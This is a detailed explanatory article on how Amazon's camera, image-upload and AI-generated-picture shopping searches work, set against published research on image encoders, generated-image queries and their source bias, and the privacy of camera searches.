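CLIP, a widely used encoder from OpenAI, reached only 15% without extra training, even with titles in the stored embeddings. Its general training on pictures and captions was not enough to reliably pick one product out of a million.

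Product text helped, but much of the improvement came from the earlier training on Amazon's catalogue and from larger models. That training also used product titles, so some of its benefit came from text too. The fourth encoder contributed less than it appears to in the last row. When the researchers trained small three-encoder and four-encoder models on the same data, both reached 58%. The larger four-encoder model reached 79% only after starting from a finished three-encoder model. The fourth encoder helped much more with searches that combine a photo with words.

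The test index held less than 1% as many products as Amazon's real one. The full catalogue has many more similar products that could fill the top ten results, so the system probably finds the exact product less often there.

The team then ran A/B tests on Amazon's customers, showing different versions to different groups. The three-encoder model raised the click-through rate of photo searches by 4.95%, and the four-encoder model raised it by a further 1.13%. These gains are relative, so if 20% of searches had led to a click before, the first model would have raised that to 21.0% and the second to 21.2%. The starting rate isn't public. The researchers think the second gain was smaller because the first model had already fixed many of the bad matches.

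Clicks are an imperfect measure, since people may also click on a product to check whether it is the right one. Shopee, an online marketplace based in Singapore, has published figures for orders as well. *Transformer-Empowered Multi-Modal Item Embedding for Enhanced Image Search in E-commerce* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model using product text and several pictures of each product raised clicks per user by 9.90% and orders per user by 4.23%. The text and additional pictures were introduced together, so the text may not account for the whole increase, but the result supports the view that better matching increases sales.

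Amazon does not appear to have published a newer account of how it matches pictures to products. Jinyu Yang and Son Tran, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also worked on a 2025 model called CoLLM, but it handles searches that combine a picture with words. Amazon may well have replaced the 2024 system since.

### When the query is a generated picture

A generated picture avoids some of the problems with customers' photos. It usually shows one well-lit object in the middle, and Amazon can have its image model draw a plain background. The picture then looks much like a catalogue image, with less clutter for the encoder to match by mistake.

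Invented details, such as a fringe the customer never asked for, are a bigger worry because the encoder includes them in the embedding. A photo can mislead the search in the same way, but its details all belong to something that exists.

Khan, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved*, ran an experiment close to what Amazon does. They used Stable Diffusion to turn written queries into pictures, then used those pictures to search 15 collections of real photographs, including pets, food, cars and textures. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as more of the matching photographs appear near the top.

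The researchers found that generated pictures made worse queries than real photographs of the right things, with an average gap of 11.6% across 14 collections.

Generated pictures also did worse than the words they came from, averaging 53.7 against 62.7 when each was used alone. The two were almost level on ImageNet, a broad collection of animals and everyday objects, but for car models the pictures scored 30.2 and the words 64.4. An image generator can draw a convincing car without getting the details of a particular make right. Shopping involves both kinds of search, since "rug" is a broad category and "cowl neck" depends on one detail.

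Using words and pictures together scored 67.9, better than either alone. The combination also scored best when queries described something without naming it, such as a flower with deep pink petals and a yellow centre, with 43.6 against 37.2 for words alone. Amazon therefore has a good reason to keep using the customer's typed words after the tap.

The worst failures came from missing details. For "hammerhead shark", the image model often left out the hammer-shaped head, so the search returned other sharks. On Amazon, the customer chooses the picture, and someone who wants a draped collar is unlikely to tap a shirt without one. The experiment lacked this safeguard, which works only for details the customer notices.

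Khan and colleagues also found that five generated pictures per query worked slightly better than one, raising the combined score from 67.1 to 68.0. A detail that appears in only one picture counts for less in a blend of five. Amazon could blend pictures this way too, but it would lose some of the information in the customer's choice.

Contrastive training creates another difficulty. Zhu and colleagues' formula treats one product as right and the other 32,767 as equally wrong, but a generated picture has only approximate matches. The order of those matches determines whether the results look sensible.

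Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by training Walmart's model on four grades of relevance. If someone searches for a grey velvet three-seat sofa, the identical sofa is an exact match, the same one in beige is a near match, a generic grey three-seater is a partial match and a velvet armchair is irrelevant. The model scored 4.9–5.9% higher on a standard measure of how the top ten results are ordered than it did when trained on only two grades. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both the training examples and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's grading patterns. Still, this kind of training suits generated pictures better than searching for one right answer does.

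Zhu and colleagues listed as a limitation that their model sometimes ranks an approximate match above the exact one. This is a flaw when a customer photographs a specific lamp, but it hardly matters when the lamp is AI-generated, because there is no exact match to find.

The shopping app Glance creates pictures of users in AI-generated outfits and finds similar clothes among 12 million real products, for more than 350,000 outfits a day. *LookSync* (Pradeep M, Pallod et al., 2025) explains that a language model first describes each garment, such as a charcoal grey polo shirt with long sleeves. CLIP turns the description into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of product pictures, and a language model then reorders the best candidates. The search takes under a second on average. The written description filters out odd details that the image model invented, but it can also lose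 details that the user liked.

Five people rated Glance's matches from 1 to 5, separately for men's and women's clothes. The ten scores for the version with CLIP ranged from 2.56 to 4.18 and averaged about 3.4. The matches were decent, though the raters disagreed a lot. Glance has a harder task than Amazon because each of its pictures contains several garments.

Amazon could reduce the mismatch by changing the pictures instead of the search. Its job advert lists "retrieval-conditioned generation" as useful expertise. This usually means finding real items first and using them to guide the image model, which would then produce rugs closer to those on sale. The advert doesn't establish that Amazon works this way, because the term is just one skill on a list.

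### Do search systems treat generated pictures differently?

An encoder's embeddings may also reflect whether a picture is generated. *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures from more than 28 image models with real photographs of similar subjects. The real and generated pictures formed separate groups in embeddings from CLIP and other encoders that had learned from pictures with text. The separation was much weaker for encoders such as DINO, which learn from pictures alone. A very simple classifier, using embeddings from the encoder with the clearest separation, told real from generated pictures with 89% accuracy on one difficult test.

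This could partly explain why DINOv2 scored 53.7 and CLIP only 41.4 when Khan and colleagues used the same generated pictures as queries. But CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, so it may simply be worse at comparing two pictures. Amazon trained its 2024 model to do both, so it's hard to guess how it would handle generated queries.

Some catalogue images are AI-generated and may carry a trace of AI generation similar to the one in a generated query. Those products could then rank higher even if their shape and colour fit less well. If every catalogue image were an ordinary photograph, the trace might lower the query's similarity to all products by about the same amount, leaving their order largely unchanged. This is an inference, and there seems to be no published test of it in a shop.

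The closest evidence comes from *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which used written queries to search a collection containing generated pictures. The researchers made a generated counterpart for each photograph in two captioned sets, Flickr30k and MSCOCO. They merged the photograph's five captions into one description, used Stable Diffusion to generate several pictures from it and kept the one most similar to the original. Human judges found the real Flickr30k photograph more relevant to the caption in 46% of cases, the generated picture more relevant in 14%, and the two equally relevant in the rest.

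The researchers then mixed the real and generated pictures and ran six search models on them. The table shows how often each model ranked the right real photograph or its generated counterpart first in Flickr30k.

| Search model | Real photograph first | Generated picture first |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% |
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% |
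| BEiT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

Five of the six models ranked generated pictures first more often than real photographs, although people had mostly found the generated ones no better or worse. The gap ranged from none for BEiT-3 to a factor of seven for FLAVA. In MSCOCO the gaps were smaller, and BEiT-3 ranked real photographs first slightly more often. A shop could therefore have a serious problem or none, depending on its encoder. The search and image models tested were older ones, and newer ones may behave differently.

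Other researchers have found the same preference, known as source bias, in text search (*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, 2026) and video search (*Generative Ghost*, 2025).

Xu and colleagues traced the preference to a consistent shift in the embeddings of generated pictures, regardless of what the pictures showed. When they added this shift to the embeddings of real photographs in VSE, the first-place score went from a 10% lead for generated pictures to an 18% lead for real ones. The preference also grew when they trained VSE on more generated pictures. This could become a problem for any shop that trains its encoder on a catalogue with more and more AI-generated images.

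The researchers removed most of the preference by showing the model each real photograph alongside its generated counterpart and penalising it for scoring the generated one higher. When they applied the penalty to half of the cases where this happened, the lead for generated pictures fell from 10% to about 1%, and searches among real photographs alone also improved. Amazon could train its encoder the same way, since it has a huge stock of product photographs and a model that can generate counterparts for them.

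## Searching with a camera, part of a photo, or a photo and words

Five of the eight tools in Amazon's June post start from a picture of something real, such as a lamp in a café or a dress in the search results. Because the object exists, Amazon may sell that exact product. But the picture may show other things too, or the right sofa in the wrong colour. A camera search can also send Amazon pictures of people's homes and of anyone in view.

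### Lens Live

Lens Live searches for whatever the camera is pointing at. It suits someone who sees a product in a shop or at a friend's house and doesn't know its name or maker. The older camera search requires the customer to take a photo first, while Lens Live starts scanning as soon as the customer opens Lens. It shows the best matches in a row along the bottom of the screen. The customer can swipe through the row, tap an object in the camera view to focus on it, or add a match to the cart without closing the camera.

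According to Amazon's September 2025 account of Lens Live, a small object-detection model on the phone finds the main objects in view as the camera moves. No phone could hold an index of billions of products, so the search for matches has to happen on Amazon's servers. Detecting objects on the phone makes the app respond faster, and presumably the phone doesn't have to send every frame of video. Amazon doesn't say whether the phone sends whole frames, cut-out objects or only embeddings.

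Alexa for Shopping, the built-in assistant, shows short product summaries and suggested questions, and customers can also type their own. One of Amazon's examples is "Will this sofa fit through a 30-inch doorway?" To answer, the assistant needs the sofa's measurements, which it would presumably take from the matching listing. If the match is only a similar sofa, the answer may be wrong for the one in front of the camera. A wrong match matters less in another example, about removing a coffee stain from a rug, because the advice depends more on the material than on the exact product.

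When the camera can't identify an item, Lens Live describes the scene in a caption, which Amazon calls "a useful starting point" for a search. This is roughly the reverse of what the generated images do, because it turns a picture into words. Someone who can see a rattan chair but doesn't know the word "rattan" could learn it from a good caption and search for it. Amazon hasn't published an example caption or said whether tapping one starts a search.

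The 13% rise in engagement with Lens is the only published figure for the effect of Lens Live. If engagement includes swipes or products viewed, it could rise simply because Lens Live shows products before the customer presses anything. In the article with the 13% figure, Amazon also wrote that customers who used Rufus were over 60% more likely to buy something, but it gave no purchase figure for Lens Live.

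Customers can still take a photo, upload one or scan a barcode. For a product in its packaging, the barcode is the best choice because it identifies the exact item, while a camera search matches products by appearance.

### Marking one item in a picture

Amazon's Circle to Search lets customers search with part of a photo. For example, a customer who wants only the lamp from a photo of a living room can upload the photo to Lens and circle the lamp. Lens marks the selection with a box, which the customer can resize or move to another item, such as the sofa or rug.

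Cropping improves the search because an encoder computes the embedding from all the pixels it receives, including those that show things the customer isn't looking for. Zhu and colleagues shrank pictures to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding them. If the lamp takes up a quarter of the width and a quarter of the height of a square photo, it fills only 56 by 56 of those pixels, a sixteenth of the picture. After cropping, it fills all 224 by 224, so the embedding can capture much more of its detail if the original photo was sharp enough.

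A photo's background can lead to the wrong search results. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a customer searches with a photo of a haircutting set, and an encoder trained only on pairs of pictures matches the background instead of the set. Cropping the photo removes most of that background.

A crop can also be too tight. If the box contains only a patch of zebra print, the encoder has little information to distinguish trousers from a mouse pad. Software that chooses the crop also makes mistakes, so it helps that customers can adjust Amazon's box.

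Google's feature of the same name works on whatever is on the phone's screen. According to Google's *Search your screen with Circle to Search*, the user holds down the Home button or navigation handle, then circles, scribbles on or taps something. Google's search results appear on the lower half of the screen, over the open app. It is available only on some Android phones and may not work in banking or medical apps.

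Someone who sees a jacket in a social media app can search for it with Google's tool without leaving that app. To use Amazon's, they have to save the picture or take a screenshot, open Amazon's app and upload it. Google's tool also has uses unrelated to shopping, such as translating text. On newer Pixel phones, it can split a circled outfit into separate garments and find matches for each, whereas Amazon describes its tool as a way to search for one item at a time.

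### Starting from a listing or the lock screen

Customers can tap "More like this" on a product in the search results to see similar ones. The search uses the product's catalogue image as the query. Catalogue images tend to be sharp and uncluttered, so this avoids the usual problems with customers' photos. Amazon has probably already computed the product's embedding, so it may not need to encode anything when the customer taps.

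Amazon's example is a customer who loves a dress but wants it in a different length or with sleeves. Similarity search doesn't suit this well, because the products most similar to a sleeveless dress are other sleeveless dresses. Amazon doesn't mention a way to type "with sleeves" at this point, so the customer has to rely on the results including some variety.

The lock-screen widget opens Lens's camera search on an iPhone, so customers don't have to find and open the app before photographing an item. In its Lens guide, Amazon wrote that customers could use its lock-screen widgets to search and track orders "without unlocking your phone". In the June post, it said only that they wouldn't have to navigate through several apps.

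### Adding words to a photo

Customers can also add words to a photo in Lens. The words may narrow the search, for example by naming a brand, or contradict the photo, as when someone uploads a picture of a beige sofa and types "like this, but in white". The customer may also want something that looks nothing like the photo. Amazon's Lens guide, for example, suggests photographing a laptop and typing "charger".

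Zhu and colleagues combined the picture and the words with a weighted sum:

X = w · image + (1 − w) · text

Here "image" and "text" are the two embeddings, X is the combined query, and w is a number between 0 (only the words count) and 1 (only the photo counts). Adding the embeddings makes sense because the researchers had trained their encoders to give matching pictures and texts similar embeddings. The method also takes little computation, because the encoders work separately, the sum itself takes almost no time, and the result is an ordinary embedding that Amazon can compare with its stored ones. In the researchers' tests, encoding took at most 73 milliseconds for 90% of pictures and 21 milliseconds for 90% of texts.

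Suppose each embedding has just three numbers, which stand for sofa shape, beige and white. The photo of the beige sofa is (2, 2, 0). The text "like this, but in white" is (0, 0, 2), because "white" is its only word that describes anything visible. With w at 0.5, the combined query is (1, 1, 1). The table shows the combined query's cosine similarity to four products with w at 0.5 and at 0.2.

| Product | Embedding | Similarity, w = 0.5 | Similarity, w = 0.2 |
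|---|---|---|---|
| Beige sofa | (2, 2, 0) | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| White sofa | (2, 0, 2) | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Sofa with beige and white stripes | (2, 2, 2) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| White lamp | (0, 0, 2) | 0.58 | 0.94 |

With equal weights, the striped sofa comes first, because adding white to the query doesn't remove the beige. The white sofa only ties with the beige one that the customer wanted to replace. Giving the words more weight reduces the beige but also the sofa shape, so at w = 0.2 the white lamp comes first. No weight puts the white sofa first in this example, because the striped sofa ranks above it whenever w is above about 0.22, and the lamp ranks above it whenever w is below about 0.29.

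A real encoder would probably handle the phrase better, but the text encoder would still have no information about what "this" refers to, and the image encoder would have none about which colour the customer wants to change. Customers can get better results by naming the product. If "white sofa" has the embedding (2, 0, 2), the white sofa ranks first at a w of 0.2, with a similarity of 0.98.

Zhu and colleagues found that the weighted sum worked well. In their test with a million other products, adding words to the photo raised the share of searches in which the best model ranked the right product in the top ten (Hits@10) from 79% to 86%, and in first place from 54% to 64%. But they made the added text from attributes of the product in the photo, so the test measured how well words narrow a search, not whether the model could find a white version of a beige sofa.

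The type of text used in training made a large difference. The researchers trained two small models on the same data, one using only product text and the other also using customers' short search phrases. Adding words to a photo search raised Hits@10 from 58% to 61% for the first model and from 58% to 79% for the second. When the researchers tested the four-encoder model on Amazon's customers, the click-through rate of searches with a photo and words rose slightly, by 1.35%.

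They also reported that these searches did poorly when exact wording mattered, as with sizes and part numbers. This could affect two of the searches Amazon suggests. The June post invites customers to add "desired dimensions" to a photo, but a similar embedding doesn't guarantee that a sofa is 80 inches wide. In the laptop example, a mixture of "laptop" and "charger" could easily be close to listings for laptop chargers, but whether a charger fits depends on the laptop's model and connector. Amazon may have fixed this since 2024, perhaps by applying measurements as a separate filter, but it hasn't said so.

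### Processing the picture and words together

Instead of adding two finished embeddings, a system can give one model both the picture and the words, as Gupta and colleagues did at Walmart. Their model divides the picture into 256 patches, converts them into the same kind of numbers that a language model uses for words, and processes the patches and words as one sequence. Each part can then affect how the model represents the others. For example, the words "but in white" can reduce the influence of the beige patches while preserving the shape of the sofa.

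The model turns the whole sequence into a single embedding, so the search for similar products works as before. But the model needs a lot of computing power, because it has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and has to process the picture again if the customer changes the words.

A model like this needs examples of requested changes, and Walmart had no ready supply. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro find products in catalogue images and write changes that a customer might ask for. They retrieved possible matches for each query, and Gemini graded them. They then trained their model, searched with it, had Gemini grade the new results, and added these to the training data so that it included examples of the model's own mistakes. After three rounds, they had about 3.5 million graded query-product pairs, of which 1.4 million involved a requested change.

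Gemini used Walmart's four grades, from exact match to irrelevant. Under its instructions, a different shade of the requested colour was a near match, and an entirely different colour was only a partial match. If a shopper asks for the beige sofa in white, an off-white version should therefore rank above the beige original.

The training penalty makes the model respect this order:

L = log[1 + Σ exp((θₐ − θ_b) / τ)]

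Here θₐ is the angle between the embeddings of a query and a product, and θ_b is the angle for another pair with a lower grade. A smaller angle means greater similarity. The sum covers every such combination in a training batch, and the researchers set τ to 0.05. If a near match has an angle of 0.5 radians and a partial match has an angle of 0.4, the two pairs are in the wrong order, and the combination adds exp(2), or about 7.4, to the sum. With the angles swapped, it adds about 0.14.

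To test the grades, the researchers trained the same model on the same pairs with fewer grades. They scored the top ten results by giving three points for an exact match, two for a near match and one for a partial match, with less weight for lower positions, and divided the total by the score of the best possible order. Training with four grades scored 4.9% higher than training with yes-or-no labels on searches without a requested change, and 5.9% higher on searches with one. Training with three grades, with near and partial matches merged, achieved a fifth or less of that gain. The scoring rule uses the same four grades as the training, which gives the four-grade model some advantage.

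Walmart's gain from processing pictures and words together is less clear. The next table shows the share of the top five results that were exact or near matches, adjusted for searches with fewer than five such matches and averaged over home goods and fashion. Google's SigLIP 2 encoder processes pictures and words separately, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding processes them together.

| Model | Picture and words | Find something similar | Find it with a change |
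|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Separate | 50% | 35% |
| SigLIP 2 with Walmart's training | Separate | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | Together | 57% | 43% |
| Walmart's model, trained without requested changes | Together | 63% | 30% |
| Walmart's model with full training | Together | 67% | 58% |

When trained without examples of requested changes, Walmart's model handled such requests worse than SigLIP 2, which had no Walmart training. A model that processes pictures and words together evidently still has to learn what to do with a phrase such as "but in white".

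With the same training, Walmart's model beat SigLIP 2 by about 11 percentage points on both kinds of search. If its main advantage were combining pictures and words better, its lead should have been clearly larger for searches with a change. Some of the lead probably comes from the model being better in general. The results therefore support joint processing less strongly than Gupta and colleagues suggest, although the sofa example gives a good reason to expect joint processing to help.

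Walmart uses the model for part of its live visual search traffic. The researchers call it the company's first visual search system in production, but they give no figures for clicks or sales. The system can't handle a request for several products at once, such as a sofa like the one in the photo and a rug to go with it.

### Real photos compared with generated images

Clutter is a bigger problem for real photos than for generated images, but customers can often fix it. If a lamp is standing next to a sofa, they can crop out the sofa or type "lamp". Gupta and colleagues trained Walmart's model on whole pictures, each paired with the name of one object in it, so typing a word may work about as well as cropping. An invented fringe on a generated rug is harder to deal with because it is part of the rug and can't be cropped out.

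Searching with a real photo is worse for privacy than typing a description such as "round blue and cream rug". A customer who photographs a similar rug at home may also show Amazon their children, their furniture and a letter on the table. Lens Live makes this easier to do by accident, since it starts scanning before the customer has chosen what to photograph. Other people in view, such as shoppers in a store, may not know that someone is searching with a camera.

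Circle to Search probably doesn't do much to keep the rest of a room private. Amazon says the customer uploads the picture and then draws the circle, so Amazon apparently receives the whole picture. A customer who wants to share only the item can crop the photo in the phone's own editor before uploading it.

### What Amazon stores

Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2025) for its US shop covers "voice, image and camera services" but has no section on Lens. Amazon says it uses customers' images and videos to respond to their requests and to improve its services. That wording is broad enough to cover training AI models, though Amazon doesn't mention training there. Amazon also says it receives and stores any information customers provide.

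Amazon says it also collects the file names, dates, times and locations of uploaded images. Phones often save the coordinates where someone took a photo. Unless the phone removes them before uploading, a picture of a vase in a friend's home could show Amazon where the friend lives.

The US notice sets no time limit for keeping pictures. The UK version, Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2024), also sets no fixed limit, since the company keeps personal information for as long as its stated purposes require. Its legal basis for using camera input to improve services is "legitimate business interests" rather than customers' consent. UK customers can object or ask Amazon to delete their data, subject to the law. Neither notice makes clear whether Amazon keeps camera frames from Lens Live that the customer never tapped.

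Customers have more control over their questions to the assistant. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, the assistant remembers conversations across the shopping app, the website and Echo devices, and customers can review and manage them on an Alexa history page. Amazon doesn't mention whether this history includes pictures from Lens Live. It advises people not to share sensitive information that they don't want it to use, which is easier to avoid when typing than when using a live camera.

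According to Google's *Manage your Visual Search History in your Web & App Activity*, people can turn off Visual Search History and still search with images, but Google won't save those images to their account activity. Google may still use images it saved earlier to improve visual search, though users can delete them from their activity. Amazon's notices don't mention an equivalent setting for Lens. Customers can deny the app camera access in their phone's settings, but then they can't use camera search.

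## Does an invented picture help shoppers find things?

Amazon's case for the generated images rests on the vocabulary gap, the situation of a shopper who can picture a product but doesn't know the word sellers use for it. Amazon illustrates the gap with "cowl neck" and "rattan" but gives no data on how often it occurs. For the feature to help such a shopper, five things have to be true:

1. Shoppers can often picture a product they can't name.
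2. An image model can draw the product from their description.
3. They recognise the right picture when they see it.
4. A search with that picture finds closer products than a search with their words.
5. The shop sells something close to the picture.

There is good evidence that shoppers use different words from sellers and that shops usually stock acceptable matches. It's much less certain that searching with pictures works better than searching with words, and hardly anyone has tested the idea on real shoppers.

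### How often shoppers lack the word

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five subject areas (*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, 1987). In every area, two people chose the same word less than 20% of the time.

Suppose people use five words for a type of collar, all equally often. The probability that two people choose the same word is then 5 × (1/5)² = 1/5. If the search engine needs an exact match, four out of five shoppers will miss a listing that contains only one of the words, and two out of five will miss a listing that contains three.

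The researchers proposed adding words as the remedy. In a passage that the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes, they reported that long lists of alternative words, weighted by how likely people are to use them, could raise success rates three- to fivefold.

The mismatch persists in modern shops. *KuaiSearch* (2026) analyses about 3 million pairs, each matching a Chinese search query with the title of a product the shopper clicked. Of the 116,897 different words in the queries, 27% appeared in none of the titles. Many of these are probably rare words or typing errors, so the share of searches affected should be smaller. The titles also contained 328,349 words that appeared in none of the queries, but this is weaker evidence of a mismatch because titles are longer and include many details that few people search for.

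Shoppers may also describe a product because they don't know the brand name it usually goes by. *LESER* (2025), a paper on interpreting shopping queries, gives the example of "kids shoes with wheels" for Heelys. This query would suit Amazon's feature well, because the wheels are easy to draw and recognise.

Shopping sites often handle descriptive searches badly. In the 2026 search benchmark by Baymard, a company that tests how easy websites are to use, 39% of more than 170 shopping sites and apps had problems with searches that include a feature such as colour or material, compared with 20% for searches that name only a type of product. At Home Depot, a search for a refrigerator by capacity and style returned nothing, although 45 products matched. Baymard also found that people often assume poor results are all the shop has and stop looking. A shopper who doesn't know the word "rattan" might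 therefore conclude that Amazon has no rattan couches.

*EcomScriptBench* (2025) reports a higher failure rate, but for a different kind of query. The researchers entered each step of 200 plans for reaching some goal into a search engine, and about 68% of these queries returned only a limited assortment of products. These steps describe tasks more than appearances, so a picture might not have helped with many of them.

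None of these sources measures how many shoppers can picture a product but can't name it. The closest is Google's finding that over half of shoppers had struggled to find a piece of clothing they had in mind, but some of those shoppers may have known the right word and disliked the results.

A shop can also narrow the gap without pictures. Target's website and app used to match the words in a query with the words in product listings. *Retail Product Search* (Sonagara, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company added a search based on text embeddings, which can match words with related meanings, such as "woven" and "rattan". The model learned from about 20 million pairs of queries and products, drawn from records of what shoppers clicked and bought. In a four-week test on Target's customers, the new search roughly halved the number of searches with no results and raised the share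 of searches that led to an order by 0.98%.

The worst searches improved a lot but sales rose only a little, so most of Target's sales probably didn't depend on closing the gap. Amazon's pictures should therefore have to beat a good text search, since plain word matching is easy to beat. Pictures could help with one weakness of Target's method, which compares the query only with a product's text and so can't find a shirt by its draped collar if the seller never described the collar.

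### Getting from a description to the right picture

"Draped collar" is a loose description of a cowl neck, and an image model could reasonably draw a shawl collar or something like a scarf. "Woven side panels" could mean rattan, but also leather strips or coarse fabric. Showing several pictures makes it more likely that one is right, and the customer can add words if none are.

Amazon hasn't published any tests of how often its model draws what customers mean. Wu, Wan and Chang (2025) found in *VisRet* that, in tests with questions about plants and animals, OpenAI's older image model DALL-E 3 sometimes left out the feature that mattered. For example, it failed to zoom in on a cluster of flowers and to show an insect's abdomen. Clothes and furniture are probably easier, because image models are trained on so many pictures of them, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. A current model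 should also be able to draw a cowl neck from a decent description, because the style is common.

The most appealing part of Amazon's argument is that people generally find it easier to recognise a thing than to recall its name. Someone who has forgotten the term "cowl neck" will probably know the collar when they see it. Rattan may be harder to recognise, since rattan, wicker and a printed pattern can look alike in a thumbnail, but this matters little if all three lead to similar couches.

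There is some evidence that people judge such pictures consistently. *Fashion-AlterEval* (Vlachou, 2025) asked people which shoes or dresses would be acceptable substitutes for one they wanted. When the task was repeated for 40 items, the two sets of judgements agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). However, the participants could see the wanted item, while Amazon's customers have to compare pictures with a memory or a vague idea.

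### The GenIR experiment

In *GenIR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a method very similar to Amazon's. The searcher tries to find one particular image in a large collection. The searcher describes it in writing, an image model draws it from the description, and the system looks for real images similar to the drawing. The searcher then compares the drawing with the target, rewrites the description to correct the differences, and searches again.

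In one search, the target image showed a man with a giraffe. The first description led to a drawing with two giraffes. By the third revision, the description included "a giraffe head near a man's face", and the final version added the man's glasses and orange shirt.

The researchers used an AI model, Google's Gemma 3, as the searcher. They compared GenIR with two other ways of improving a description:

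- **Questions and answers.** An AI model asks about the target, for example whether a man is wearing a hat, and the system adds the answers to the query. The researchers tested an older system of this kind, ChatIR, and a stronger version that used Gemma 3.
- **Real images.** The searcher looks at the real image that currently ranks first and describes how the target differs from it.

The tests used four collections of pictures. MSCOCO has 50,000 pictures of everyday scenes, Flickr30k has 31,783 photographs of people doing various things, and FFHQ has 70,000 portraits. Clothing-ADC, the closest to a shop's catalogue, has over a million pictures of clothes in 12,000 narrow categories.

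GenIR did best on all four datasets. On Clothing-ADC, it put the target in the first ten results (Hits@10) 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the next best method. On FFHQ it reached 70%, compared with 52%, and on Flickr30k it led by 8 to 15 percentage points throughout.

For MSCOCO, the researchers also searched with GenIR's written descriptions directly, without the drawings. The table shows Hits@10 for both, and for ChatIR.

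| Revisions of the description | ChatIR's words | GenIR's words | GenIR's drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.56% | 74.47% | 89.71% |
| 1 | 65.26% | 79.09% | 93.11% |
| 5 | 72.14% | 88.79% | 96.85% |
| 10 | 73.64% | 92.33% | 98.01% |

Searches using words took six revisions to reach 89.71%, the rate that searches using drawings achieved at the start. If this carried over to shopping, Amazon's feature would save people a lot of retyping.

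### What GenIR leaves open

The drawings could help by making a better query than the words or by showing the searcher what to correct. Yang and colleagues credit the second effect with much of GenIR's success, but their figures mainly support the first. The drawings were 15 points ahead before Gemma had received any of them, when there was nothing to correct.

The drawings also don't seem to have helped Gemma write better descriptions than the other methods did. After five revisions, a search with GenIR's description found the target 88.79% of the time, compared with 89.97% for the stronger question-and-answer system and 90.70% for the method with real images. After ten revisions, all three were at about 92%. Yang and colleagues concluded that GenIR's descriptions were better, but they compared them only with those from ChatIR, which relied on older models.

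These comparisons are less firm because the researchers don't explain how they searched with words. They used the BLIP-2 encoder for the drawings but don't name the one they used for the text. A weaker text encoder could account for part of the 15-point lead. The length of the descriptions could also contribute, since Gemma could write up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and some text encoders cut off long inputs. CLIP, for example, reads at most 77 tokens. If the text encoder cut off the descriptions here, the image model may have received details that the word search never used.

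Gemma, the searcher, also worked differently from a shopper. It had the target available the whole time, so no detail was lost and the goal never changed, and it wrote long, complete descriptions. Amazon's customers type a few words on a phone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people often start with a partial or fuzzy mental image, which may change as they search.

The researchers' statement that 86% of the drawings were useful for refining a query comes from one annotator, who looked at 100 drawings next to their targets and judged whether each would help someone improve the description. The annotator didn't search for anything. All the drawings came from the ninth round, after many corrections, and the researchers noted that drawings from the first six rounds often lacked significant details. Most shoppers would presumably tap a picture or give up long before a ninth round.

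### Words and pictures with the same encoder

Wu and colleagues made the comparison that GenIR lacks. They used the same encoder for both kinds of query, so a better picture encoder couldn't explain a difference in results. They ran everything twice, once with CLIP and once with a newer encoder, E5-V. They also compared the pictures with a stronger alternative, a search in which a language model first rewrites the query to emphasize the features that matter.

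Their largest unfiltered test asked for photographs that answer 391 questions about plants and animals, such as how many petals a certain flower has. They scored the first ten results from 0 to 1, higher when more of the right photographs were near the top. With CLIP, the original questions scored 0.355, the rewritten ones 0.360 and generated pictures 0.431. With E5-V, the rewritten questions scored 0.368 and the pictures 0.452. This is fairly good evidence that a picture can be a better query than words.

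Searching with the pictures also worked better than searching with the original words in two tests based on everyday scenes and wildlife. But the researchers had kept only the hardest queries, where neither encoder had put a right photograph first when searching with the original words. Almost any new method would look better on these queries, because they were chosen for the old method's failures.

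The quality of the image model mattered a great deal. The next table is from a test that used CLIP and had 50 questions, each comparing two species.

| Query | Score for the first ten results |
|---|---|
| Original question | 0.423 |
| Picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.467 |
| Picture from FLUX.1-dev | 0.501 |
| Picture from Qwen-Image | 0.501 |
| Picture from DALL-E 3 | 0.554 |
| Question rewritten by a language model | 0.575 |
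| Picture from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.579 |
| Picture from gpt-image-1, low quality | 0.585 |
| Picture from gpt-image-1, high quality | 0.632 |

All the pictures gave better search results than the original question, but only those from the strongest models did better than the rewritten question. The test used 50 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. Amazon needs pictures within about a second, which usually means using a smaller model or fewer steps. Image models have improved since 2025, so a fast one may now beat the rewritten question. If it doesn't, Amazon would get better results by having a language model rewrite the question, for example by changing "draped collar" to "cowl neck", instead of generating a picture.

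In GenIR, by contrast, the choice of image model made little difference. After five revisions on MSCOCO, the five models tested scored between 94.6% and 96.9%. An error in one feature of an everyday scene does little harm because many other features help to identify it, whereas a search for a cowl neck depends heavily on one feature.

A shop can also search with the words and a generated picture together. Khan and colleagues found that this worked better than searching with the words alone, and they confirmed the result with three other versions of CLIP.

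A generated picture probably improves some searches, mainly those that describe a visible detail without naming it. A name such as "cowl neck" or "rattan" is already a good query, so a picture is likely to add little.

### Whether the shop has something close

An accurate picture is of little use if nobody sells anything like it. Vlachou's study suggests this is seldom a problem for ordinary clothes. The study covered 200 shoes and 200 dresses from test collections of 4,658 and 2,454 items. Vlachou told participants that the item they wanted was unavailable, showed them 14 similar ones, and asked which, if any, would do instead. Participants found at least one acceptable substitute for 190 of the shoes and 181 of the dresses, and 3.5 on average. They often explained their choices by colour, followed by pattern and shape, all of which a picture can show.

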